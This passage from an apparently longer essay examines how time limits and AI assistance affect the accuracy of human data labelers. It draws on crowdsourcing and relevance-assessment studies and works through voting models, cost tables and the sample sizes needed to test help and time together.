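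Extra time alone did almost nothing. The theory of overtrust suggests that participants saw little reason to spend the extra seconds checking because they believed the AI was wrong 15% of the time, when it was actually wrong 40% of the time. Seeing a confidence level of "low" gave them a reason to check. However, no group saw the confidence levels with equal time limits, so the information might have worked just as well under those conditions.

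The AI's confidence also didn't separate good predictions from bad ones very well. The AI was right about 70% of the time when its confidence was high and 60% of the time overall, which implies about 50% when its confidence was low. With the corresponding error rates of 30% and 50% and a κ of 20 seconds, the checking model predicts that moving from equal limits to 10 and 25 seconds would catch only 0.4 more errors per 100 items. The experiment was far too small to detect that difference, so it is weak evidence against dividing time unequally when error rates differ as much as 40% and 2%.

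### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes a fixed κ, but people may get worse at finding errors as errors become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They may have given up sooner, which would fit the model, but in *No stone unturned*, people who turned virtual cubes to look for a letter missed more targets when targets were rare even though they searched for just as long. People could therefore miss a larger share of a more reliable assistant's errors even if they spent as long checking. The share of items left wrong would probably still fall, since missing 30% of errors leaves 0.3% of items wrong if the assistant gets 1% wrong, while missing 7% leaves 3.5% if it gets 50% wrong.

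Errors also differ in how hard they are to find. Koopman's curve suited many military searches, but de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, noted its drawbacks in other applications. If half of an assistant's errors take an average of one minute to find and the other half take nine, a labeler finds 62% of them in three minutes, compared with 45% if they all take an average of five. After 15 minutes, the labeler has found 91% instead of 95%. Short checks are therefore worth more than the simple model implies, and long ones miss more errors. The logarithmic formula for checking time also no longer holds. Lijo proves, however, that whatever the shape of the curve, overtrust can't make a labeler slower or reduce the number of escaped errors.

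Some errors are beyond the labeler however long the check lasts. The freelancers who spent 20 minutes researching GPT-4's answers on law and medicine ended up no more accurate than GPT-4. If a labeler can recognise only a share g of the errors, the escape rate at the best stopping point becomes

q(1 − g) + q†.

When g is 80% and the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, 2.85% of items contain an escaped error instead of 0.85%. Lijo's surprising result then no longer holds, because a better assistant reduces escaped errors as well as checking time.

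Finally, the model leaves out the chance that checking turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the labeler spoils 0.2% of the right answers with each minute of checking. When the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, accuracy peaks after about 12 minutes and then declines. When it is wrong 1% of the time, the labeler spoils right answers about as fast as they find errors from the first minute, so almost any check lowers accuracy.

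## How should a time limit be set?

The most reliable way to set a time limit is to try several, with and without the assistant, and choose the combination with the lowest total of labeling time and harm from uncaught errors. Short limits often reduce accuracy less than expected, and may not reduce it at all on easy items. An employer who pays several people to label each item can also pay for more labels per item instead of giving each person more time, but extra labels help much less when everyone uses the same assistant.

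### Limits that cost little accuracy

Some of the best evidence comes from tasks in which people judge whether a document is relevant to a search topic. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) compared crowdworkers' judgments with those of professional assessors and found that time limits improved the crowdworkers' judgments. Quality was highest with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

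The improvement may have come from imposing a minimum time rather than a maximum. In the experiment behind the 25-to-30-second figure, workers couldn't answer until the document disappeared, so those who would have answered sooner had to wait. When workers had a cap of 15 or 30 seconds but could answer early, they agreed with assessors on a four-level relevance scale about as often as workers with no limit. The exact peak is also uncertain, because the experiment with fixed display times covered only five topics and agreement fluctuated from one display time to the next.

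In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) tested time limits that let participants answer early. The 48 participants, nearly all students, each judged the relevance of 120 newspaper articles, half of which were relevant. They had 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article and saw either the full text or one paragraph chosen by an algorithm. When time ran out, the text disappeared, but they could still answer.

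| Limit | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, excerpt | Mean time, full text | Mean time, excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 69% | 72% | 9.3 s | 8.7 s |
| 30 seconds | 70% | 71% | 14.1 s | 10.4 s |
| 60 seconds | 72% | 73% | 21.4 s | 12.7 s |

Chance could explain the differences in accuracy, but not the differences in time. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), which describes the same design with 60 participants, also found that 15-second limits made people faster without significantly affecting quality. Participants preferred the excerpts with a 60-second limit. Since excerpts alone saved a similar amount of time, an employer who has good excerpts may not need a tight limit.

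The excerpts in Rahbariasl's experiment were probably better than most employers could get, because the algorithm had learned from the official relevance judgments, which also served as the answer key.

The shorter limit also changed the kind of mistake people made. Participants called 23% of the irrelevant articles relevant with 60 seconds and 30% with 15 seconds, a difference too large to put down to chance. With 15 seconds they also recognised slightly more of the relevant articles (68% instead of 64%), which kept overall accuracy level. The shorter limit might therefore suit a law firm that must not miss a relevant document better than someone assembling a clean set of examples.

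How much a time limit hurts depends on how hard the items are. Chang, Yang and Igarashi showed this in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles* (2022), in which 24 people labeled three sets of images. Half saw a five-second timer, which they could overrun, and were told to guess when unsure. The other half were told to take all the time they needed, and earned 1.5 times as much.

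Both groups were right about 97.6% of the handwritten digits. On pictures of clothing, which are easier to confuse, the careful group took 4.2 seconds per image, compared with 3.1 for the other group, and was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.1%. On old handwritten Japanese characters, which even Japanese readers find hard, the careful group took 6.1 seconds compared with 3.4, but its accuracy was 60.1% compared with 58.1%, a difference that could be chance. Extra time does little when people already know the answer or have no way to work it out.

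The break-even error cost was much lower for clothing than for the Japanese characters. The careful group spent about 24 extra seconds for each error it avoided on clothing, and about 138 on the characters, if the two-point gain there is real. Image classifiers trained on the better clothing labels were also two to five points more accurate.

Labelers may also speed up on their own without getting worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues analysed how three native speakers labeled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets without a time limit. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch.

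Agreement among the three labelers eventually fell, from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh on a scale that corrects for chance, but the drop did not coincide with the gains in speed. Labeling sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most steeply after speed had levelled off. The labelers also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

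The time between the first and last person's labels predicted agreement much better. Agreement was 0.98 when all three people labeled a tweet within a minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think people share a frame of mind when they work at the same time, though the three might also have been sitting together and talking. In either case, slowing these labelers down might not have restored agreement.

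### One slow label or several fast ones

An employer with a fixed amount of labor per item can buy one slow label or several fast ones and take a vote. If three labelers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

The invented labeler from the opening section, working without help, is right 60% of the time after one minute, 75% after three, 85% after six and 90% after twelve. Three such labelers with one minute each reach only 65% by voting, well below what one of them reaches in three minutes. With six minutes each, the three reach 94%. A single labeler given the same 18 minutes would have to gain four points in the last six to match them. It is better to give one person more time while accuracy is still rising steeply, and to add people once it has flattened.

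The relevance experiment fits this pattern. With about 150 seconds of labor per document, five or six judgments of 25 to 30 seconds did better than 25 judgments of six seconds or three of 50 seconds.

For simple visual questions, accuracy stops improving with more time so early that very fast labels can work. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, showed workers a stream of images for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. People pressed the key about 0.4 seconds late, after several more images had gone by. Because each worker saw the images in a different random order, a statistical model could combine the late key presses to infer which images had prompted them.

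Five workers at this speed used a combined half second of labor per image, while three workers at their own pace used 5.1 seconds. In both groups, 97% of the images picked out were correct, but the fast group found only 81% of the images it should have, compared with 96% for the slow group. Ten fast workers closed that gap with a fifth of the slow group's labor. These results were partly due to an image classifier, which gave the model a first estimate for each image.

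The method also worked for short news articles. Two workers given two seconds per article were almost as precise as three who took 14 seconds, though they too missed more. It worked badly when workers had to react to images without a dog. They caught only 31% of those images at a tenth of a second each and needed half a second to catch 90%. Checking a text for errors is probably closer to this case, because a labeler has to check the whole text before concluding that nothing is wrong.

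Disagreement between votes can also show which items need more time. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) had 30 people identify dog breeds from photographs that disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Voting preserved quality, and people's votes disagreed on the images they needed longer to judge. An employer could start with short limits and send only the disputed items to someone who has more time.

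### Voting with a shared assistant

Voting gains less when labelers share an assistant, because they then make more of the same mistakes.

Suppose the assistant is right on 80% of items. Labelers who see its answer are right on 95% of those items and 40% of the rest, so each scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 84%. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would score 93.1%. But the majority is right on 99.3% of the items the assistant gets right and only 35.2% of the others. Its overall accuracy is therefore 86.5%, so the two extra votes per item add 2.5 points instead of 9.

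Adding still more people lowers accuracy. Five labelers score 86.3%, and as the group grows, its accuracy falls towards 80%, the assistant's own score. On the items the assistant gets wrong, each labeler is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger group's majority vote is more likely to be wrong.

Three unaided labelers who were each right only 77% of the time would match the three assisted ones if their errors were independent. Errors are never fully independent, because hard items mislead many people in the same way. But the effect seems real, since voting helped much less on Bowman and colleagues' exam questions when people shared an assistant.

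Disagreement between labelers also becomes a less reliable sign of error. In the example, all three labelers agree on a wrong answer for 4.3% of items, compared with 0.4% if their errors were independent. An employer who rechecked only disputed items would miss about ten times as many of these errors.

A simple remedy is to have one of the three labelers work without the assistant. If that person is right 75% of the time on every kind of item, the majority's accuracy rises from 86.5% to 88.3%, even though the unaided labeler is less accurate than the colleague they replace. If the items the assistant gets wrong are also hard for people, and the unaided labeler is right on only 60% of them but still on 75% overall, the majority's accuracy is 87.1%. The unaided labeler may need a longer time limit than the other two.

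### From pilot to limit

A sensible first step is for the employer to run a pilot with no time limit and record how long each item takes with and without AI help. The spread of times matters more than the average. In the relevance experiment, workers in the United States who had no limit took a median of 13 seconds per document but an average of 24, because a few took several minutes. A limit set at the average would have cut off about a quarter of the judgments.

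Labelers may get faster during a pilot, so a time limit based on their first batch can be too loose. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, careful labelers took about four minutes to label their first 50 pictures of clothing and under three minutes to label the next 50, while their accuracy rose from 74% to 80%.

The pilot shows only how long people take, so the employer also has to test several limits. Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015) did this in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, where they varied the time workers had for a task and modelled the effect on the error rate. Reasonable limits to test are the times by which a quarter, half and nine tenths of the pilot's unassisted labels were finished. Parrish and colleagues also based a limit on pilot times, but tested only that one in their main experiment.

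Krishna and colleagues used a quicker method. They let people work at their own pace, then shortened the display time until precision began to drop. An employer can find a workable speed this way with little effort, but can miss a rise in one kind of error by measuring only another. Krishna's fast workers kept their precision but overlooked more images.

The employer must also decide what happens when time runs out. Rahbariasl's participants overran the 15-second limit on 18% of articles, and a system that rejected late answers would have lost those judgments. Lim and colleagues limited only how long people could see the image, so that nobody lost an answer they had already worked out. They recommend such limits partly to make flat-rate pay fairer, and their participants preferred the shorter ones.

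Next, someone who doesn't know which labelers had help has to audit a random sample of labels from each condition, checking them against answers produced without the assistant. When about 15% of labels are wrong, an audit of 540 items gives the error rate to within three percentage points.

The last step is to add up the costs. If a label takes t minutes, a share e of labels contain an escaped error and each such error takes c minutes to deal with later, the average cost of an item is

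t + ec.

The table applies this to the same invented labeler, using the accuracy figures from the opening section. Each entry gives the total minutes per item, first without help and then with it, assuming the labeler uses all the time allowed.

| Limit | Error costs 30 minutes | Error costs 100 minutes | Error costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 13.0 → 10.0 | 41 → 31 | 241 → 181 |
| 3 minutes | 10.5 → 8.4 | 28 → 21 | 153 → 111 |
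| 6 minutes | 10.5 → 10.2 | 21 → 20 | 96 → 90 |
| 12 minutes | 15.0 → 15.6 | 22 → 24 | 72 → 84 |

If avoiding an error is worth half an hour, the best choice is a three-minute limit with the assistant. At 100 minutes per error, the best choice is six minutes with the assistant, and at ten hours it is twelve minutes without it. An employer who sets the limit before deciding whether to add an assistant could end up with the wrong combination. Different limits for different items may also be better if the items differ greatly in risk.

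### Testing assistance and time together

Researchers who want to know whether assistance helps more under a short limit need a crossed design, which tests every combination of assistance and time limit. The simplest version has four groups, with and without help under a short limit, and with and without help under a long one. Researchers should assign labelers to groups at random. Keeping each labeler under one limit is safer than moving people between limits, because Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept hurrying after their timers were removed.

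A standard way to analyse the results is

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × help + b₂ × short + b₃ × help × short,

where "help" is 1 for labelers with the assistant and 0 for the others, and "short" is 1 for the short limit and 0 for the long one. Here b₁ is the benefit of help under the long limit, and b₁ + b₃ is its benefit under the short one. The interaction term, b₃, is the difference between those benefits. If help adds ten points under the short limit and five under the long one, b₃ is five points.

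Interactions are hard to measure because the estimate combines the random error of all four cells. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4p(1 − p) / d²

independent judgments, where p is the typical accuracy. For a five-point interaction near 75% accuracy, n is about 2,350, or 9,400 judgments in all. Detecting a five-point difference between just two cells takes half as many judgments per cell. A ten-point interaction needs only about 590 per cell.

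Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each labeler judges m items in one cell, and any two of those judgments have correlation r, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 items per labeler and a correlation of only 0.05, it nearly doubles, to about 4,600 per cell. Recruiting more labelers therefore helps more than giving each one more items. Using the same few items for everybody creates a similar problem, so the analysis should allow for differences between items as well as between people.

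Rahbariasl's experiment crossed time limits with assistance in the form of excerpts. The excerpts added three points under the 15-second limit and one under the 60-second limit, an interaction of about two points. With 960 judgments in each cell, the experiment could reliably have detected only an interaction of about eight points or more, if the judgments were independent. Rahbariasl tested the effects of time and excerpts separately but didn't test their interaction.

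The choice of scale can also change the conclusion. Suppose help raises accuracy from 60% to 70% under a short limit and from 90% to 93.3% under a long one. In percentage points, help is three times as valuable under the short limit. But help multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.56 under both limits. A logistic regression, the usual method for right-or-wrong answers, would therefore show no interaction between help and the time limit. Percentage points are the better scale for an employer because they correspond directly to the number of errors.

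An employer can choose a limit without first proving an interaction. When an error is counted as 100 minutes, the two best options in the cost table are six minutes with help and six without, and they differ by only one minute per item. Telling them apart would take a very large experiment, and choosing the wrong one would do little harm. A much smaller pilot could rule out the one-minute limit, which is worse by at least 11 minutes per item.
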